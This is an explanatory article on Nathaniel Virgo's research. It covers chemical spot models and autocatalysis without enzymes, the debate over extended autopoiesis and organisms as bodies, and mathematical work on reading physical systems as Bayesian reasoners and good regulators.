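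In an empty square, the supply term restores about 97% of the food within 100 time units, so the square becomes a good place for spots, with no spots in it yet. A tailed spot can travel 0.4 distance units before the next disturbance, which is most of the way across such a square. The tail is a parasite that constantly consumes some of its host's B, but it helps the host by carrying it and its descendants into new areas before their competitors arrive. Weeds have a similar advantage on bare soil, although other plants outcompete them in established vegetation.

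Origin-of-life researchers have usually treated parasitic reactions as a threat to early metabolisms and as a reason the first organisms needed compartments. In the experiment, however, a parasite is useful, but only where disturbances keep opening up empty space.

### Can a spot have parts with functions?

Alvaro Moreno and Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo had argued in 2009 that simple dissipative structures are a poor starting point for understanding life. In their view, such a structure is "all or nothing" because a chemical either takes part in the pattern or does not, and removing it may destroy the pattern but will not adjust it in any specific way. Organisms, by contrast, have parts that do different jobs. Moreno and two other colleagues defined this more precisely, requiring a self-maintaining system to produce different structures in identifiable places, each of which must help in its own way to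 maintain the whole.

Froese and colleagues replied that the tail meets these requirements. It has a definite location, and it produces movement, which helps the spot under some conditions. The spot also survives if it loses its tail, so the structure can lose a part without being destroyed.

This is a counterexample to the claim that a simple dissipative structure cannot have a removable part with a specific effect. It is less clear that the effect counts as a function under Moreno's definition. The disturbances strike at random, so a moving spot seems as likely to be in the wrong place as a stationary one. Movement mainly benefits the spot's descendants, by taking them to empty areas. A spot also cannot make a tail from scratch. It supplies the B that maintains the tail, but must first pick up some C from a passing neighbour.

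The researchers do not claim to have modelled a living system or realistic prebiotic chemistry. They describe the spots' heredity as limited, since a spot can only inherit a tail or lack one. The model also does not show the open-ended growth in complexity characteristic of life. The spots' behaviour is a by-product of the reactions that maintain them, whereas most organisms have separate mechanisms for regulating their behaviour. Froese and colleagues thought that more complex behaviour might also require solid structures, which the model cannot form. They speculated that genes may first have helped to regulate behaviour or development within a single lifetime, and only later become a means of inheritance.

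### A structure that adapts without reproducing

Spots can adapt to a disturbed environment only because some of them reproduce more successfully than others. Virgo's droplet model, based on Pask's ear, shows how a single structure could adapt without reproducing. *Adaptive growth processes* recounts how the metal threads in Pask's 1950s experiment came to distinguish between two sounds. Virgo explained this as the "canalisation of fluctuations". The structure keeps changing at random, and when a change improves the rewarded behaviour, the driving force increases and reinforces that change. But someone outside the system has to choose which behaviour to reward, whereas spots persist or die without being set a target.

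### Autocatalytic cycles without built-in catalysts

The Gray-Scott model assumes that an autocatalyst already exists. Enzymes drive the metabolic cycles in modern cells, and *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) still examines how such cycles could have emerged before enzymes existed.

A well-known approach, started by Stuart Kauffman, assumes a large set of polymers (chain molecules), each with some probability of catalysing each reaction. *Evolution before genes* explains that sets of molecules that catalyse one another's formation appear once this probability is high enough. This shows how catalysts can form a self-sustaining set, but it assumes that catalytic molecules already exist. *Enumeration of Autocatalytic Subsystems in Large Chemical Reaction Networks* contrasts such models with networks of small molecules, in which catalysis emerges from the reactions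 themselves.

Virgo and Ikegami (2013), in *Conservation Laws and Thermodynamics in Chemical Reaction Networks*, built a very simple network of this kind. Its molecules are chains of identical units. A₁ is a single unit, A₂ is a chain of two, and so on up to a maximum length n. Any two chains can join if the result is not too long, and any chain can break in two:

A_i + A_j ⇌ A_(i+j)

The net rate of each reaction is a_i a_j − k a_(i+j), where the a's are concentrations. Every reaction can run in both directions, as thermodynamics requires, and no molecule has a special ability to catalyse anything.

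If nothing enters or leaves, the system settles into equilibrium. Virgo and Ikegami prevented this by holding A₁ at a concentration of 100 and A₂ at 0.1, with k equal to 10. The concentration of A₁ in equilibrium with that much A₂ would be only 1, so the system strongly tends to turn A₁, the food, into A₂, the end product.

When the longest chain had six units, the concentrations of the other molecules grew exponentially for about two time units and then levelled off. The growth came from an autocatalytic cycle:

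- A₃ + A₁ → A₄
- A₄ + A₁ → A₅
- A₅ + A₁ → A₆
- A₆ → 2A₃

Adding up the four steps and cancelling A₄, A₅ and A₆ gives

A₃ + 3A₁ → 2A₃

Both sides contain six units, so the cycle balances. Each turn converts three units of food into one more A₃, although none of the steps is autocatalytic by itself. The same four reactions can run backwards and turn A₃ into A₁, so the direction depends on the supply of food.

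Virgo and Ikegami saw no exponential growth when the longest chain had five units or fewer, because the intermediates, which are neither food nor end product, have at least three units, and only a chain of six or more can split into two of them. When the maximum was seven, exponential growth occurred through a different cycle. The reaction between A₆ and A₃ then ran in reverse, joining pairs of A₃ into A₆, which slowed the growth.

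Ordinary catalysis can arise in the same way. If A₄ gains two units of food (A₁) and the resulting A₆ splits into A₄ and A₂, the net reaction is 2A₁ → A₂, and the A₄ can react again. A₄ has acted as a catalyst, although the model's rules don't specify it as one.

Virgo and Ikegami called this kind of growth "prebiotic chain reactions" in the subtitle of *Autocatalysis Before Enzymes* (2013). They later proved mathematically, with Simon McGregor, that autocatalysis must occur in such a model under suitable conditions, according to Carroll's *Prize-winning paper sheds light on the origin of living systems* (2014). McGregor said that earlier models had made the wrong simplifications, and that catalysis emerges from cycles of ordinary reactions if researchers take the flow of energy seriously.

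### Growth faster than exponential

In *Complex Autocatalysis in Simple Chemistries* (2016), Virgo, Ikegami and McGregor suppressed the direct reaction from food to end product, so the energy difference between the two could drive only indirect routes. Simple autocatalytic cycles formed and grew exponentially. When the researchers also prevented these cycles from forming, more complex cycles appeared and growth became faster than exponential.

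The difference depends on how many members of the cycle have to react with each other in a single step. In the cycle above, each step needs only one member, with or without a unit of food. If x is the amount of the cycle's members, the growth rate is proportional to x, and each doubling takes the same time. In a more complex cycle, two members may have to react with each other, which makes the growth rate proportional to x². Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, until food runs short or other reactions intervene.

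Such a cycle can also have a threshold. If growth is gx² and decay is kx, the amount increases only when x is greater than k/g. The mixture can therefore stay inactive indefinitely, but a large enough disturbance can make it active and it will then stay active. The autocatalyst in the Gray-Scott model has the same kind of threshold, because its growth is proportional to b². This threshold makes the spots precarious, so the polymer model suggests that ordinary reactions could supply the kind of autocatalysis that spots need.

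The formose reaction, which makes simple sugars from formaldehyde, is a real example of autocatalysis without a catalytic step. *On the Emergence of Autonomous Chemical Systems through Dissipation Kinetics* attributes its autocatalysis to the reaction network as a whole, and suggests that chemists may have overlooked other examples because they usually carry out reactions one step at a time to get the highest yield.

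The polymer model makes autocatalysis easier than it would be in most real mixtures, because every combination of chains can react and all the joining reactions have the same rate constant. Real molecules also take part in side reactions that can drain a cycle. Virgo and Ikegami acknowledged that they had not solved this problem. They also found that concentrations rose to unrealistic levels as they allowed longer chains. The model assumes a well-stirred mixture, so its cycles do not form separate individuals.

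## The cell membrane, the limits of an organism and the later account of agency

A chemical spot is a distinct individual although it has no membrane. A cell does have one, but in 2009 Virgo, Matthew Egbert and Tom Froese argued that we should not assume the cell ends there. The membrane marks off the cell as a unity in space, as the definition of autopoiesis requires, but it does not determine which processes belong to the network that makes up the organism.

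In his 2015 talk, Virgo expressed this as a difference between an organism's "physical boundary" and its "operational limits". For example, when a bacterium swims towards sugar, the swimming takes place partly in the surrounding water, but it brings in the sugar from which the bacterium rebuilds its enzymes, its membrane and the motors it swims with. Swimming therefore helps to regenerate the network and is arguably part of it.

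### Feedback through the environment

Maturana and Varela described an autopoietic system as a homeostatic machine that keeps its own organisation constant, somewhat as a thermostat keeps a temperature constant. They also considered a homeostatic machine M whose output affects its input through the environment. They wrote that anyone who describes such a machine is really talking about "a larger machine M' which includes the environment".

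Virgo, Egbert and Froese applied this remark to organisms. Where a bacterium swims affects what it senses and eats next, so its feedback loops run through the environment. By Maturana and Varela's reasoning, the organism would then be the larger machine. Virgo, Egbert and Froese concluded that a radically extended version of autopoiesis, in which the network reaches beyond the body, was intended in one of the founding works. The remark could also be read more weakly, to mean only that anyone who includes the loop is describing M' instead of M, in which case M could still be the organism.

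Virgo added a physical argument in his talk. Molecules continually cross a cell's membrane, and the membrane can break and re-form, so what is inside the cell is not well defined at the molecular level.

If the network extends into the environment, it is hard to say where it stops. A bacterium doesn't affect the Sun, so the Sun is not part of any of its feedback loops, but plants and animals affect the air they breathe. Virgo did not offer a sharp limit. He pointed out that some processes, such as hobbies, contribute to a person's life without being necessary, and that others, such as smoking, do harm. He preferred to think of the living world as a "rich tapestry in which individuals sometimes emerge".

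The argument mattered to a debate about whether the mind extends beyond the body. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers had proposed the extended mind hypothesis, that objects outside the head can be part of a person's mind. Their best-known example is a notebook that a man with memory loss relies on to remember things. Enactivism seemed incompatible with this hypothesis, because if the mind depends on self-production, and self-production stops at the body's edge, the mind should stop there too.

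Di Paolo (2008), in *Extended Life*, answered that cognition is a relation between an organism and its world and therefore has no location. He added that supporters of the extended mind had ignored what makes a thinker an individual. Virgo, Egbert and Froese instead denied that self-production stops at the body's edge. Their view removes the conflict but does not show that the notebook is part of its owner's mind. For an enactivist, the notebook would presumably also have to help sustain the network that makes up its owner.

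### Is an organism a body?

The journal *Adaptive Behavior* published a long exchange on this question, online in 2019 and in print in 2020. Villalobos and Razeto-Barry (2020) opened it with *Are living beings extended autopoietic systems?*, arguing that extended enactivists had misinterpreted the theory. They held that its purpose was to identify living beings as discrete bodies, which the environment surrounds but does not constitute. They conceded that the original wording allows the extended reading, so they proposed a new one: a living being is an autopoietic body.

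In *Living beings as autopoietic bodies*, Villalobos (2019) defined a body as a system that resists the spreading of its components enough to remain an identifiable object. It need not be solid or have a sharp edge, so a star counts as a body. A bacterium is a body because its membrane and the cohesion of its contents keep most of its molecules from drifting away.

Villalobos's main argument for the new formula concerns autocatalytic networks. Such a network produces its own components, so he thinks it satisfies the original definition even when its molecules are free to diffuse. Few biologists would call it alive, and the new formula excludes it by requiring a body. He accepts that a hurricane is a body, but the formula excludes hurricanes because they consist of flows of matter, not chemical reactions that produce components.

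Villalobos applies the same emphasis on chemistry to technology. If a device regulates a patient's insulin through a wireless link to a smartphone, the patient's control system extends beyond the body, but the network of chemical reactions does not, so the phone is not part of the living being. He reasons the same way about a thought experiment by another commentator, Peeters, in which a brain kept alive in a vat controls a distant body by radio. He counts two living beings, the brain with its vat and the remote body, which together form one system for sensing and moving.

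Virgo (2019), in *The necessity of extended autopoiesis*, continued to identify the organism with the network. He argued that the body is a biological solution to the problem of keeping an organism distinct from its environment and from other organisms while it still engages with them, and that it also preserves what is distinctive about the organism as an individual. Two bacteria in one drop of sugar water show why this is a problem. Both networks involve the same water and sugar, and if their enzymes mixed freely there would soon be only one network. Separate bodies keep the networks apart and let each accumulate damage, mutations and other traces of its own history.

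This explains why nearly all organisms have bodies even if an organism is more than its body. However, it leaves open which outside processes belong to which organism. If both bacteria feed on the same sugar, the sugar's diffusion seems to belong to both networks, and Virgo would need to explain how two organisms can share a part.

In *Putting Autopoietic Bodies Under Pressure*, Stapleton (2019) objected to the embodied account on the grounds that one can judge resistance to dissipation only against certain background conditions. Villalobos replied that this is true of everything that exists, and that the test is whether the system's own structure is necessary to hold it together under the conditions at hand. This test can be difficult to apply to chemical spots. A spot's molecules constantly diffuse away and decay, but it replaces them fast enough to stay in one place. Whether it is a body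 depends on whether replacing lost components counts as resisting their loss.

Villalobos also denied that he had reduced organisms to bodies. In his view, body and network make each other possible and matter equally. Villalobos and Razeto-Barry accepted that living beings normally form part of broader autopoietic systems that include the environment. The two sides agree on much of the biology and disagree largely about whether to call the body or the larger system the organism. Simon McGregor, who had written about hurricanes with Virgo, was among the commentators who doubted the scientific value of the discussion. Maturana also took part and, according to Villalobos, thought the new formula was basically correct but redundant, because he already regarded living beings as discrete systems that continually generate a molecular border. This counts against the radically extended reading of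 Maturana's early work, though he may have changed his mind since the 1970s.

In *Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality*, Kliska and Nehaniv (2024) ask whether a self-producing entity needs a spatial boundary at all. The 2009 argument did not go that far, since it kept the boundary's role of marking off a unity in space. If self-production is possible without a boundary, a membrane may be one of several ways for an entity to stay distinct, as the spots also suggest.

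### Two kinds of autonomy

Virgo had worked on a related question in 2007, when he, Froese and Eduardo Izquierdo reviewed what artificial life researchers mean by "autonomy". They found no agreement and proposed distinguishing two kinds. Behavioural autonomy concerns what a system does, such as coping with its surroundings without outside control, while constitutive autonomy means that the system produces and maintains itself as a distinct entity. A bacterium has both kinds, while a robot that finds its own way around a building has only behavioural autonomy, because people build and repair it.

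The distinction helps place Virgo's later work. His research on spots and organisms was largely about how a system constitutes itself. In his mathematical work on agency, he starts with a system that already exists and asks when an observer can describe it as having beliefs and goals.

### Reading a physical system as a reasoner

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, asked when it makes sense to say that a physical system has beliefs about the outside world. They began with a "machine", which has a set of possible states and changes state, perhaps at random, whenever it receives an input. An interpretation map assigns each state a probability distribution over something the machine cannot observe directly, and an observer reads this distribution as the machine's beliefs.

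The observer cannot assign beliefs arbitrarily, because they must change as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose the machine is in state y, receives input s and moves to state y'. For every hypothesis h about the hidden variable, the interpretation must satisfy

ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) = P(s | y) ψ(h | y')

Here ψ(h | y) is the probability of h that the observer reads from state y, φ(s | h) is the probability of input s if h is true, and P(s | y) is the overall probability of s according to the machine's beliefs in state y. The equation is Bayes' rule, with the updated belief read from the new state. It applies when the hidden variable stays fixed, and a more general version covers one that changes over time.

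One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one for one kind of input, such as a coin landing heads, and down by one for the other, such as tails. An observer can read it as comparing the hypothesis that the coin lands heads with probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that it lands heads with probability 1/3. State n then means odds of 2ⁿ to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis.

In state 3 the odds are 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9. If the coin now lands tails, Bayes' rule halves the odds, because tails is half as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. The counter moves to state 2, which represents the new odds of 4 to 1. Heads would have doubled the odds to 16 to 1 and moved the counter to state 4. The counter therefore matches Bayes' rule, although it only adds and subtracts.

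Virgo and colleagues used probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, which make the odds 3ⁿ to 1. Under that reading, state 3 of the same counter means 27 to 1. Both readings are consistent, so nobody could tell which is "correct" by examining the counter's internal workings. The designer might have intended one of them, but that intention lies outside the counter.

The beliefs can also be false. A fair coin fits neither hypothesis, but the interpretation remains consistent because it depends only on how the counter responds to its inputs. The researchers wanted to allow for this, since a system that reasons well in one environment might end up in another.

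Consistency still rules out many interpretations. If a machine with finitely many states can move from any state to any other after any input, it must have the same beliefs in every state. The counter needs infinitely many states. A real one that stopped at 10 would be inconsistent, because another heads should double the odds but the state would not change. Real devices may therefore fit many such interpretations only approximately, and the researchers left approximate reasoning to future work.

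The 2021 theory covers systems that form beliefs. In 2023, Biehl and Virgo extended it to agents that also choose actions based on their beliefs.

### Models in control theory

Control engineers have a separate tradition of saying that systems contain models. According to their internal model principle, under certain assumptions, a controller that can cancel a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl, Virgo and colleagues (2025) asked whether this kind of model is related to Bayesian beliefs.

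In control theory, one system models another if it behaves like a simplified version of it. A twelve-hour clock models the time of day in this sense. It shows 3 at both 3 a.m. and 3 p.m., and an hour later it correctly shows 4 in both cases. Baltieri and colleagues reversed this relation by treating each state of the model as a belief that the world is in one of the corresponding states. On this reading, a clock showing 3 "believes" that it is either 3 a.m. or 3 p.m. These beliefs are possibilistic, meaning they list what could be the case without assigning probabilities.

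They proved that every model of this kind yields a consistent Bayesian interpretation, provided that neither system receives outside inputs. But the resulting reasoner is very simple. Like the clock, it never learns from observation, and its possible beliefs never overlap. They concluded that the Bayesian notion is the more general one.

They also questioned the principle's assumptions. The principle assumes that the controller ignores its inputs once the system has reached its target, but a controller working against random noise has to keep reacting to them. The standard version also assumes that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system, which they found hard to justify.

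### Does every good regulator have a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. They proved this only for the simplest of the best regulators. Artificial life also seemed to provide counterexamples, such as Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles. Their sensors connect directly to motors, so a vehicle can steer towards a light with no apparent model of where the light is.

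In 2025 Virgo and colleagues proved a different theorem, which avoids the internal model principle's assumptions and allows an agent to sense only part of its environment. They start with an agent and an environment that affect each other, and a "good set" of combined states that the observer counts as success. The agent is a good regulator if some of these states form a "regulating set", a group that the system never leaves once it enters.

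A simple thermostat shows how beliefs follow from this definition. Its task is to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees. Each minute the room warms by one degree if the heating is on and cools by one degree if it is off, and then the thermostat reads the temperature. It turns the heating on at 19, turns it off at 21 and changes nothing at 20. Once under way, the system cycles through four combinations:

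- heating on at 19 degrees
- heating on at 20 degrees
- heating off at 21 degrees
- heating off at 20 degrees

These form a regulating set. The "on" state occurs only at 19 or 20 degrees, so an observer can read it as the belief that the room is at one of those temperatures. The "off" state can likewise be read as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21.

These beliefs change consistently with the thermostat's readings. If the heating is on and the reading is 21, the thermostat switches to "off", and its new belief includes the true temperature. If the reading is 20, a perfect reasoner would know the temperature exactly, whereas the thermostat in its "on" state still treats 19 as possible. Under the theorem, a reasoner may forget information in this way, but it may not rule out anything that its previous beliefs and the new reading leave possible.

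The same construction works for every good regulator, including one that regulates itself. For an animal that regulates its body temperature, the good set specifies states of the animal, but the beliefs are still about its environment.

The theorem deals with the apparent counterexamples by allowing trivial models. A doorstop holds a door open merely by existing, so an observer can attribute a model to it. But the doorstop has only one state, so its beliefs never change, and there is little reason to take them seriously. Virgo and colleagues place many artificial-life agents somewhere between a doorstop and a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, because these agents rely partly on their internal state and partly on their bodies and surroundings. For the same reason, the researchers reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone designing a regulator should start by building a model.

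Because the theorem applies even to doorstops, it cannot by itself distinguish agents from other things. Doing so would require a measure of how far a model is from trivial, and the researchers say much work remains on this question. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), by other researchers, already applies the theorem to observers in hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points.

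The observer has to make three choices before attributing beliefs and goals: which system to treat as the agent and where to draw its boundary, what it is trying to do, and how it does it. Virgo and colleagues do not think the system alone determines any of these. Its physical dynamics limit the possible interpretations, but two observers could still attribute different goals and beliefs to it.

They suggest several ways of reducing the observer's role. One could study every possible boundary and goal together, or score the choices. One could also follow autopoietic theory in treating self-maintenance as more fundamental than other goals, and define the good set as all the states in which the system still exists.

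### Links between the early and later work

This last suggestion is the clearest documented link between Virgo's two periods of research. Virgo and colleagues also note that, according to autopoietic theory, organisms maintain their own organisation as well as quantities such as body temperature. They say that expressing this mathematically is a challenge beyond the scope of their paper. Virgo was thus still considering the earlier question, but the theorem does not answer it.

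The early and later work also involved some of the same people. McGregor worked with Virgo on hurricanes, autocatalysis and the 2021 paper, and had been developing his own account of when observers can treat systems "as if" they were agents. The 2025 paper acknowledges the influence of discussions with McGregor and with Harvey, Virgo's doctoral supervisor.

In a 2015 talk, between the two periods, Virgo said he had left out the debates about mental representation and genetic information, which he thought were deeply related and a "rich seam of possible future ideas". He later took up part of this subject with interpretation maps, which are an account of representation. In the talk he also described a spot as having a "boundary of viability", beyond which a disturbance destroys it. The 2025 paper opens with the same concept, which it traces to Ashby.

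However, Virgo and his co-authors mostly credit other sources for the later ideas. The 2021 paper cites Daniel Dennett's view that one can treat a system as having beliefs when this helps to explain it, and Bart Jacobs's mathematical treatment of Bayesian updating. The 2025 theorem arose partly from an attempt to simplify Karl Friston's free energy principle, a theory in which living systems behave as if they were inferring the causes of what they sense. The main text of the 2021 paper does not mention autopoiesis, entropy production or Jaynes.

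Any influence from Virgo's thermodynamics is therefore an inference. Jaynes treated probabilities as a description of what an observer knows, and the later work also treats them as knowledge, not physical frequencies. But in the climate work the beliefs about the atmosphere are the observer's, whereas an interpretation map attributes beliefs to the system itself. The boundary problem also appears in both periods. For the atmosphere, Virgo looked for a rule that would fix the boundary by asking which processes could affect the heat flow, but in 2025 he and his colleagues left the boundary to the observer.

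The larger machine M' may also have a counterpart in the later mathematics. The good set and the regulating set consist of states of the agent and environment together, and beliefs appear only once an observer divides the two. Virgo could therefore hold both that an organism's network runs through its environment and that the organism has beliefs about that environment, as long as the division is part of the observer's description. No source records that he arrived at the theorem this way.
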